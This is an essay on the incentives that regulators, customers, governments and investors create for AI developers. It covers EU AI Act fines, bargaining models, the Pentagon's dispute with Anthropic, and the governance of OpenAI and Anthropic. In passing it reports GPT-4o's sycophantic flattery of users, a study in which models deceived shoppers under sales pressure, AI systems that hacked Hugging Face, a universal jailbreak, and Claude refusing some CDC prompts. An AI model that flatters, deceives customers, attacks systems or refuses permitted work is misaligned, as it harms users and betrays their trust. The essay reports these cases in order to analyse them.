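In principle, the people who stand to lose 12 could make their own offer. Martimort's *When Olson Meets Dahl* models two opposed interest groups that try to buy favours from a policymaker. When everyone knows what each member of a group wants, the groups organise efficiently and the policy accurately reflects both sides' interests. When members' preferences are private, each can understate its interest and leave the others to pay, which weakens the group's influence. Customers largely avoid this problem because buying the product already rewards the developer, but people worried about a release have no comparable purchase to make.

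Hidden information on the developer's side, such as what waiting would really cost it, makes small stakes count for even less. In Martimort and Stole's model, a principal who offers more to an agent with high costs also ends up overpaying an agent with low costs, who can pass itself off as the other. Each principal therefore shades down what it is willing to pay. If a unit of the agent's activity is worth sᵢ to a principal, that principal behaves as if it were worth

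max(sᵢ − F(θ)/f(θ), 0),

where θ is the agent's hidden cost, F(θ) the probability that the cost is no higher than θ, and f(θ) the density at that point.

Suppose the correction F/f is 0.3. One principal that values a unit at 1 acts as if it were worth 0.7. Two principals that each value it at 0.5 both subtract 0.3, so together they act as if it were worth 0.4. If their values are 0.8 and 0.2, they act as if it were worth 0.5, because the second drops out and only the first subtracts 0.3. A hundred principals that each value it at 0.01 would offer nothing, because each value is below 0.3. Martimort and Stole found that, in general, a group with some large and some small stakeholders has more influence than a group of equals.

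### What the EU can threaten

*Article 101* of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

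The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer that takes in €30 million a year, it is half a year's revenue. For a large developer the 3% limit applies, and a very fast-growing company benefits because the limit is based on the previous year's sales. At its third-quarter 2025 rate, Anthropic's sales over four quarters would be $5.6 billion, so a fine decided in 2026 could be no more than about $170 million, compared with the earlier guess of $850 million for the cost of a three-month delay.

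A fine decided in 2027 could be far larger. Anthropic's revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026 was $28.6 billion. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, the ceiling will be at least $1.37 billion, which is more than the guessed cost of delay. Even then, the developer would wait only if it put the chance of a maximum fine above about 62%. (The $850 million is lost revenue. Lost profit would be smaller, and so would the necessary chance.)

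A maximum fine is probably much less likely than that. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and set a proportionate fine. It must also show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December, over AI systems that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If a developer saw an even chance of the Commission opening a case, and an even chance of it then winning, the expected cost of a $1.37 billion fine would be about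 $340 million.

### How a ban differs from a fine

A fine lowers what the developer earns from an action, but investors or customers who want that action enough can make up the difference. To set a sufficient fine, the regulator therefore needs some idea of how much the action is worth to them. If the regulator can forbid the release beforehand, it doesn't need to know that figure, because a ban rules out release whether it is worth 9 or 900 to the other principals.

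Withdrawal after release is weaker because it can take away only what the release brought in. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the regulator orders the model off the market before anyone has gained from it. Investors and customers still expect 6, two thirds of their 9, so the developer has no reason to wait. Unless withdrawal is certain or the launch is expensive, the developer loses little by trying. A fine can exceed the gains, so it can deter the developer even when detection is unlikely, if the maximum fine is high enough and the company can pay it.

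A ban also applies only in the jurisdiction that imposes it. If a third of the 9 came from Europe, a European ban would remove 3, and the developer would release everywhere else. The AI Act's fine is a share of worldwide turnover, so it also depends on revenue earned outside Europe.

The AI Act combines the two tools oddly, using fines to enforce limits on a model's availability. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it may fine a provider that ignores the request, with the same 3% ceiling. A developer willing to defy the Commission openly would therefore weigh another capped fine against the value of staying on the market, though defiance would probably also frighten off some of its European customers.

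### Rival governments with payments and threats

Governments that want opposite things from the same developer can offer money or contracts as well as threaten penalties, and which they use can change the result. Suppose one government values an early release at 5 and another values a delay at 8. If both can only pay, the second outbids the first by offering just over 5, and the developer delays the release and keeps the money.

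Now suppose that both governments can only threaten, for instance with the loss of contracts, and that threatening costs them nothing. The first can do 10 in damage and the second only 6, so the developer releases and suffers the 6. This goes against the government that cared more and leaves the developer 6 worse off instead of 5 better off. Free threats favour whoever can do the most damage, rather than whoever is willing to give up the most for its preferred outcome, as payments do. This is an inference from a very simple example, and it depends heavily on threats being free.

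Evidence from relations between states suggests that threats are not free. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) models two rival powers that use direct payments and economic threats to win over third countries, and measures both tools with Cold War data. The tools brought countries into political alignment but were expensive. If threats cost a government something, its willingness to bear that cost matters again, and the outcome should move back towards the one with payments. Unlike a country, an AI company can also move some of its business elsewhere.

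### When nobody bids for the compromise

When the developer has more than the two options considered so far, the principals can settle on a bad equilibrium because each bids only for its favourite. In this example, the developer can also choose a limited release to vetted customers. For brevity, investors and customers act as one bidder, and the regulator can reward the developer too, perhaps by approving its next model sooner. The regulator's values are relative to a full release.

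| | Release now | Limited release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to investors and customers | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Value to the regulator | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Total value | 9 | 17 | 12 |
| Truthful offers: investors and customers | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Truthful offers: regulator | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Favourites only: investors and customers | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Favourites only: regulator | 0 | 0 | 9 |

With the truthful offers, every option earns the developer 4, so it chooses the limited release, which has the highest total value. The developer always breaks ties this way in the model, though a bidder could add a penny to its offer to make sure. When each bidder bids only on its favourite, the developer is offered 9 for either extreme and nothing for the limited release, and it delays.

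Neither side can improve on the second outcome by changing only its own offer. The regulator would have to offer at least 9 for a limited release to beat the other side's bid, which would leave it with 1 instead of 3. Investors and customers would have to offer 9 for something worth 7 to them. Yet both sides would prefer the truthful equilibrium, where the regulator keeps 8 and the other side keeps 5. The developer prefers the second outcome, where it earns 9 instead of 4, so it has little reason to suggest a compromise.

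Bernheim and Whinston gave a similar example, in which two bidders compete for an object that can be split. Splitting it is worth 12 in total, but in one equilibrium both bid only for the whole object, which is worth 8 to the winner. If each expects the other to bid only for the whole, neither gains by bidding on a part. They argued that truthful equilibria are nevertheless the natural ones to expect, partly because the strategies are simple and partly because bidders who can talk to each other would agree to abandon the other equilibria.

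Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, ran a laboratory experiment comparing truthful equilibria with what they called natural equilibria, in which each principal offers money for at most one option. A natural equilibrium always exists and takes much less computation to find than a truthful one. In the game they used, the two kinds of equilibrium lead to different choices. The agent chose the natural equilibrium's option in 65% of matches and the truthful equilibrium's option in less than 5%. They published a later version as *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (2001).

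The theory did better in another experiment. In *Games played through agents in the laboratory*, Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020) had people act as principals and computers act as agents. Their model extends the menu auction to several agents and predicts an efficient outcome. It predicted the chosen actions very well, but people's offers differed systematically from the equilibrium ones. A model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, explained the differences. The outcome can therefore be efficient even when offers don't match the theory's, but Kirchsteiger and Prat's result shows that efficiency can fail badly when bidding on one favourite is the easier strategy.

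*Horizontal and Vertical Conflict* (Galiani, Long and colleagues, 2016) also tested the prediction that conflict benefits the agent. Two principals offered an agent contributions for choosing a tax-funded level of public spending. The researchers made the principals disagree more by giving them increasingly unequal starting sums. The agent earned more as the conflict grew, though less than the theory predicted. The gap was smaller, but still present, among participants who had scored well on a quiz about the rules.

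Regulators and investors have expert staff and far more time than a laboratory participant, so they may be better at finding compromises. But they also face many more options than an experiment offers, which makes a full set of offers harder to work out, and public campaigns for or against a release tend to name one favourite. The AI Act has a procedure that could help. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In the example, the developer could use the dialogue to propose the limited release, but it would want to do so only if it expected to do worse by holding out.

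## When customers reward safety and when they work against it

In the example with three principals, customers valued only capability. If they also valued safety at 0.5 per unit, as much as they value capability, the developer's safety effort would rise from 0.12 to 0.27. Many real customers care about safety because a model that fails while they are using it costs them money. How much this helps depends on which failures customers pay for and whether they can tell a safer model from a less safe one.

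### Why a business would pay for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the mistake damages the agency's reputation rather than the provider's. The provider still has a reason to improve safety, because agencies will pay more for access to a safer model.

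The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm separately over the price of access. Each firm can add safety training of its own before the firms compete for consumers. If the provider trains on n units of safety data and firm i adds kᵢ, the firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(kᵢ + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident costs that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because a provider's general data helps a firm less than data about the firm's own business.

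The provider pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, since each firm keeps some of its gain when it bargains with the provider over price. Suppose the provider and each firm split the gain equally, firms pay a flat subscription for access, and ρ is ½. If the firms also do safety training, the provider invests only about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would jointly gain by paying for more safety work, but they bargain one at a time, after the provider has spent the money.

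In that case the shortfall wastes money without making the products less safe. Each firm adds safety training until it reaches the level it wants, so they all pay separately for training that the provider could have done once. The products may be less safe when customers rely entirely on the provider for safety training.

Competition among the firms pushes safety both up and down. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each firm aims for more safety than would maximise their joint profit. With five firms, β equal to 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, each aims for about 53% more. But competition also shrinks each firm's sales, which reduces its savings from avoiding accidents. With five such firms instead of two, each aims for about 17% less safety.

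The provider also invests less in safety when it charges by the token, as Anthropic mostly does, than when it charges a subscription. In the five-firm example, the difference is 27%. According to Tsoy, rival providers would lower the price of access without changing safety investment, as long as customers find it difficult to switch. That condition is doubtful for customers who pay by use and can leave quickly. All these figures come from assumed values, and nobody appears to have measured how much more customers pay for safer access.

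Accidents hurt firms in the model only through fines and lost reputation. The model's main measure of welfare is profits plus what consumers gain from their purchases, without subtracting the harm that accidents do to those consumers. Subtracting that harm, as an appendix does, can surprisingly lower the best level of safety investment if much of the harm remains however much anyone invests. This is because safer AI models lower firms' costs, so firms sell more and expose consumers to more of the remaining harm.

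The model leaves out people who are not customers, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency loses nothing when a stranger uses the same AI model to break into a hospital's computers, so it has no reason to pay for safeguards against that.

### What customers can see

A refusal looks like a defect to customers, who notice when a model refuses a request but cannot identify any attack that a refusal prevented. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

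Even specialists may be unable to check a developer's safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. Ordinary businesses have much less access than the institute, so they had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

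Whether users immediately like an answer is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

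OpenAI had some warning, as some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and the company went ahead without a specific test for sycophancy. Afterwards it promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch, even without firm numbers. The episode resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers, with ratings in place of test scores. Users noticed the sycophancy within days, which suggests that customers can correct an obvious fault, but a mildly sycophantic model might have pleased them for months.

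Public rankings have a similar weakness. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of 27 equally good versions will look better than it is. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer.

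LMArena, which runs the site, disputed parts of the analysis. It argued that every developer was free to submit more versions and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. It was willing, however, to change how it chose which models voters saw. It had already updated its rules that April, after a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one Meta released won a high rank. In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to businesses, including AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may now be its customers.

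### Models told to sell

A business that buys access to a model may profit from answers that harm its own customers. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models behaved when a business told them to put sales first. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each one, a model advised a customer on a range of products, and the products with the highest profit margins were the riskiest for the customer.

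Petrova and Burden ran every scenario at five levels of pressure. The instructions were neutral at the lowest level, while at the highest they made revenue the only measure of success and banned any caveat that might make a buyer hesitate. One AI model played the shopper, and another scored each conversation from 1 (protecting the shopper) to 10 (complying fully with harmful instructions). They called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

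Claude Opus 4.5 had no catastrophic failures, and GPT-5.2 had them in 2% of scenarios. Rates for the other six models ranged from 17% for Llama 3.3 70B to 41% for Grok 4.1, which falsely told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. The average score was 1.08 with neutral instructions and about six times that under the strongest pressure. Higher stakes did not make the models more careful, and five of the eight complied significantly more in the more dangerous scenarios.

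Claude Opus 4.5 was both the scoring model and the model that performed best. Petrova and Burden compared its scores with those of other models and human raters and found almost no favouritism. However, they report more than 350 catastrophic conversations in one place and 500 in another. Commercial pressure can't explain every failure, because one of the worst conversations took place under neutral instructions. In it, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan to hide a trip to Syria from their parents.

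The experiment measured how products follow a business's instructions, not how the hope of revenue affected the companies that trained them. All eight developers want businesses to use their models, yet their failure rates ranged from 0% to 41%. Wanting business customers evidently doesn't force a developer to build a model that will deceive consumers for those businesses. The experiment can't show whether the more careful developers lost any sales.

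The argument that business customers will pay for safety has a gap. In Tsoy's model, a firm wants fewer accidents because it bears their cost. But a shop that sells a diabetic an unsuitable supplement makes money from the sale, and it will want a more careful AI model only if the harm leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a bad reputation for the shop.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's model Claude and could do far more than switch suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the department told Anthropic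 to remove every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The department held that it should decide how to use its tools within the law. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

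Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

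Congress feared that adversaries might sabotage military computer systems, so it created one of the powers that Hegseth later used. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael set out why that power applied to Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, questioned the use of its technology in one of them, and become hostile in the press.

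Anthropic replied that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and that the department tested each new model before deployment. The government dropped its argument about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future model. In common agency terms, this is a worry about hidden action, and any buyer of an AI model could have it about any developer.

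Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude either, and it had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, so compliance depended on the department's willingness to keep to the contract.

Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and a different court reviewed each one, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had also contradicted itself. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential just before he declared it a risk, and the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

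The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation and refused in April to suspend it. The court weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

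On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought the label reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* made a broader argument for the government's side, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

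According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its October request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from other dealings with the company.

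### When a customer can also punish

An ordinary customer can take away only its own business. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average, about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A company suing over its losses has reason to estimate high, but even $1 billion would be five times the value of the whole agreement.

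Most of that difference would come from other customers. In the basic theory, each principal sets only its own rewards. Hegseth's order would have forced every military contractor to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so one principal would have changed what many others could offer. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

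A customer with government power is an intrinsic principal, even after the developer has turned down its business. The department was free to choose another supplier, but Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, held that the wider measures used the government's sovereign power and went well beyond its power as a party to a contract. The label that the appeals court upheld falls between choosing another supplier and those wider measures, because it also stops the Pentagon's contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

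Acting on the threats also had drawbacks for the government. Hegseth himself had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, despite the label, as Transformer noted. A principal that needs an agent's work also loses something by cutting the agent off, so its threat to do so is less believable.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but this is weak evidence about how much pressure a developer can resist. The company may have valued the restrictions for their own sake or expected other customers and its staff to reward it for them. Lin also suspended most of the measures within a month, so they never had their full effect. As Lin pointed out, Anthropic's later growth is inconclusive for the same reason.

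The Pentagon did want safety of a kind, since a model that stops working during an operation could get soldiers killed. But the two restrictions protected people who weren't paying for Claude, such as Americans whom the government might watch. OpenAI also announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the department could avoid Anthropic's restrictions and still have access to advanced AI.

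## How investors influence a developer's decisions

The Pentagon spent little on Anthropic's models but could still do the company great damage. Investors supply enormous sums, but they can't order others to stop dealing with a company, and usually the worst they can do is refuse it more money. A company's managers also answer to both investors and regulators, an arrangement that economists analysed long before AI companies existed.

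### Managers who answer to shareholders and regulators

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), compared regulated private firms with state-owned firms. *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem* (Carrasco, 2010) summarizes the trade-off they found. Managers of a private firm respond to both shareholders and regulators, which weakens the managers' incentives, but nobody expropriates what they have invested.

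Hidden information weakens the managers' incentive to cut costs. Shareholders value a cost saving as profit and the regulator values it as lower prices for the public, but only the managers know how hard savings are to find. As in Martimort and Stole's model, each side therefore reduces the reward it offers. The managers keep less of each dollar saved than they would under a single principal, so they try less hard.

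Something similar could happen at an AI developer that finds a cheaper way to test its models. The regulator may respond by demanding more tests, and shareholders may take whatever saving is left. The managers who found the cheaper method gain little from it and have less reason to look for the next one. (The example is an inference, since Laffont and Tirole were not writing about AI.)

A government that owns a firm can turn the valuable things its managers build to other public purposes, and managers who expect this put less into building them. Engineers at a government-owned AI laboratory might hold back for the same reason. But private ownership protects their work only to the extent that the state respects that ownership. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions, which would have overridden the company's owners.

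Adding a principal can strengthen incentives. In Carrasco's model, a firm runs two projects, and working harder to cut costs on one makes it harder to cut costs on the other. A single regulator of both projects tolerates high costs, because asking for less effort reduces the profit the firm makes from its private information. This works less well when each project has its own regulator, because if one asks for less effort, the firm works harder for the other and keeps much of its profit. Both regulators therefore insist on lower costs, and the firm invests more beforehand because it expects to keep more profit.

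Investors who care about products and a regulator who cares about safety might compete for a developer's attention in a similar way. Carrasco also cites a 2005 paper by Costa, Ferreira and Moreira, in which two strongly biased principals can do better than one because their biases offset each other. On that view, a developer that answered only to its investors might work harder in total but do less for safety.

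### Votes, board seats and further funding

A shareholder's vote matters mainly in electing directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. An investor with a seat on the board also learns things that other shareholders don't, such as a worrying test result or a dispute over a launch date. That investor can therefore see some of what the developer hides from its other principals.

Money gives investors influence for as long as the company needs more of it. In February 2026 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, in three instalments of $10 billion. That would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) recorded the second instalment on 1 July and gave 1 October as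 the date for the third. Paying in instalments can keep a company attentive to an investor between payments, but it probably has only a small effect here because SoftBank had already committed to pay, subject to customary closing conditions.

Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that whoever controls the capital, computing power or knowledge a start-up needs can sway its decisions without a vote. Large technology companies often invest for reasons other than profit on the shares, such as early access to new technology or a bigger market for their own products. Even a director devoted entirely to the public interest may give way to such an investor if the company would otherwise fail.

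In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he returned to his post within a week. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could offer the staff jobs and the computing power to continue their work there.

### The OpenAI restructuring of 2025

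OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing this arrangement with one in which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

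SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the terms of its 31 March 2025 agreement to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April. It would receive up to $30 billion more in December if it had recapitalised its "economic waterfall", the rules for who gets paid first and how much, by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026. Otherwise the second payment would be $10 billion. Up to $20 billion, half of the whole investment, thus depended on OpenAI changing how it shared out its profits. The announced terms did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

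The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, so they could have challenged OpenAI's recapitalization plan in court. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". People with no shares in OpenAI and no contract with it therefore had a principal acting for them, which the public usually lacks.

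On 5 May, five weeks after the SoftBank agreement, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman told employees that the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general (Fortune, 2025). Negotiations over the details lasted until late October.

On 27 October, the California Attorney General (2025) listed the terms on which the state would not object to OpenAI's restructuring, and Delaware announced similar terms the next day. When deciding safety and security matters, the new corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the corporation but may attend its board meetings and must receive the same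 information as its directors.

The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the corporation's control or mission. The notice gives the state time to sue but no power to veto the change. California secured a commitment that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state, which has more to do with jobs and taxes than with safety.

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the result with the earlier plan. The signatories of the campaign's first letter to the attorneys general included three Nobel laureates.

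| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned; OpenAI confirmed its removal in May 2025 | No |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety decisions |
| Priority in safety decisions | Mission | At best, a balance of mission and profit | Mission only |
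| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. It objected that the mission comes first only in safety and security decisions, when profit might also conflict with it in others, such as lobbying.

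SoftBank got what it had asked for and paid in full. Its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) dates the last payment to 26 December. By then SoftBank had invested $30 billion under the agreement and other investors had added $11 billion, for a total of $41 billion, slightly more than the $40 billion planned.

The restructuring was a visible decision, so SoftBank and the attorneys general could bargain over it much as principals do in a menu auction. Their demands were compatible. SoftBank's condition was about profits, while the attorneys general cared most about who would make safety decisions, and OpenAI could satisfy both. SoftBank's deadline probably helped the attorneys general too. A lawsuit would not have had to succeed to cost OpenAI $20 billion, because one that lasted past the deadline would have been enough. (This is an inference from the dates and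 the terms.)

### How independent is OpenAI's foundation?

Shareholders gained some power over the corporation's directors. According to *Not For Private Gain*, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at closing as 26% for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. If votes follow those holdings, the other shareholders could remove a director over the Foundation's opposition only if Microsoft joined them and about nine tenths of all non-Foundation shares were voted for removal. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

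The overlap between the two boards seems a more serious weakness. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also served on the corporation's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. One of the seven was due to leave the corporation's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards have to put the mission first when they act for the Foundation, but weigh it against profit when they act for the corporation. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is arguably an exception, but he was reinstated, which supports Weissman's point.

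The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Its 26% was worth about $130 billion, so a safety decision that lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation $13 billion on paper. That is about half the $25 billion it has promised for health research and technical work on resilience to AI. It can also get more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

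In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair presents the stake as an advantage, writing that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025). The $130 billion stake may let the Foundation do more good, but it may also give its directors more to lose by halting a release.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic limits investors' power mainly by limiting their votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of shares in the company's October filing. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide. According to the filing, buyers "generally will not be able to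 affect the outcome" of any vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share in Anthropic, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google, which also sell Anthropic computing power, are among the holders of Class N shares. These shares have no vote except where the law requires one, so the two companies have to exert influence through their business with Anthropic, as Weiss would expect.

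If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, so outside shareholders could decide the outcome. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days, so five departures would be enough. The trust's share has no expiry date, although an amendment could change its powers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust for now, but leaving the trust in charge once enough founders have gone. If that reading is right, the trust currently protects the company from investors better than it protects the public from the founders.

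The founders are also large investors. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and together they own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price. The pledge doesn't remove the incentive entirely, because any charity that receives the shares will also want them to be valuable. The trust has no financial stake in the company, and in that respect it is more independent than OpenAI's foundation.

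### What it costs to keep investors at a distance

The argument for these structures follows from the release example, in which investors gained 6 from an early launch and the public lost 12. If investors can replace the directors, they may remove a board that chooses to wait. Without that power, investors can still sell their shares or refuse new funding, but the directors keep their jobs and can accept some loss for the sake of safety.

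Critics reply that a board with a mission may make decisions that cost shareholders money, and that investors who expect this will pay less for the shares. Some call this danger "Ben and Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker whose independent board went to court in 2022 to stop its owner, Unilever, from selling the brand's business in Israel. Before Anthropic's flotation, Axios noted that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A developer that pays more for capital has less to spend, including on safety research, and a less careful rival may overtake it.

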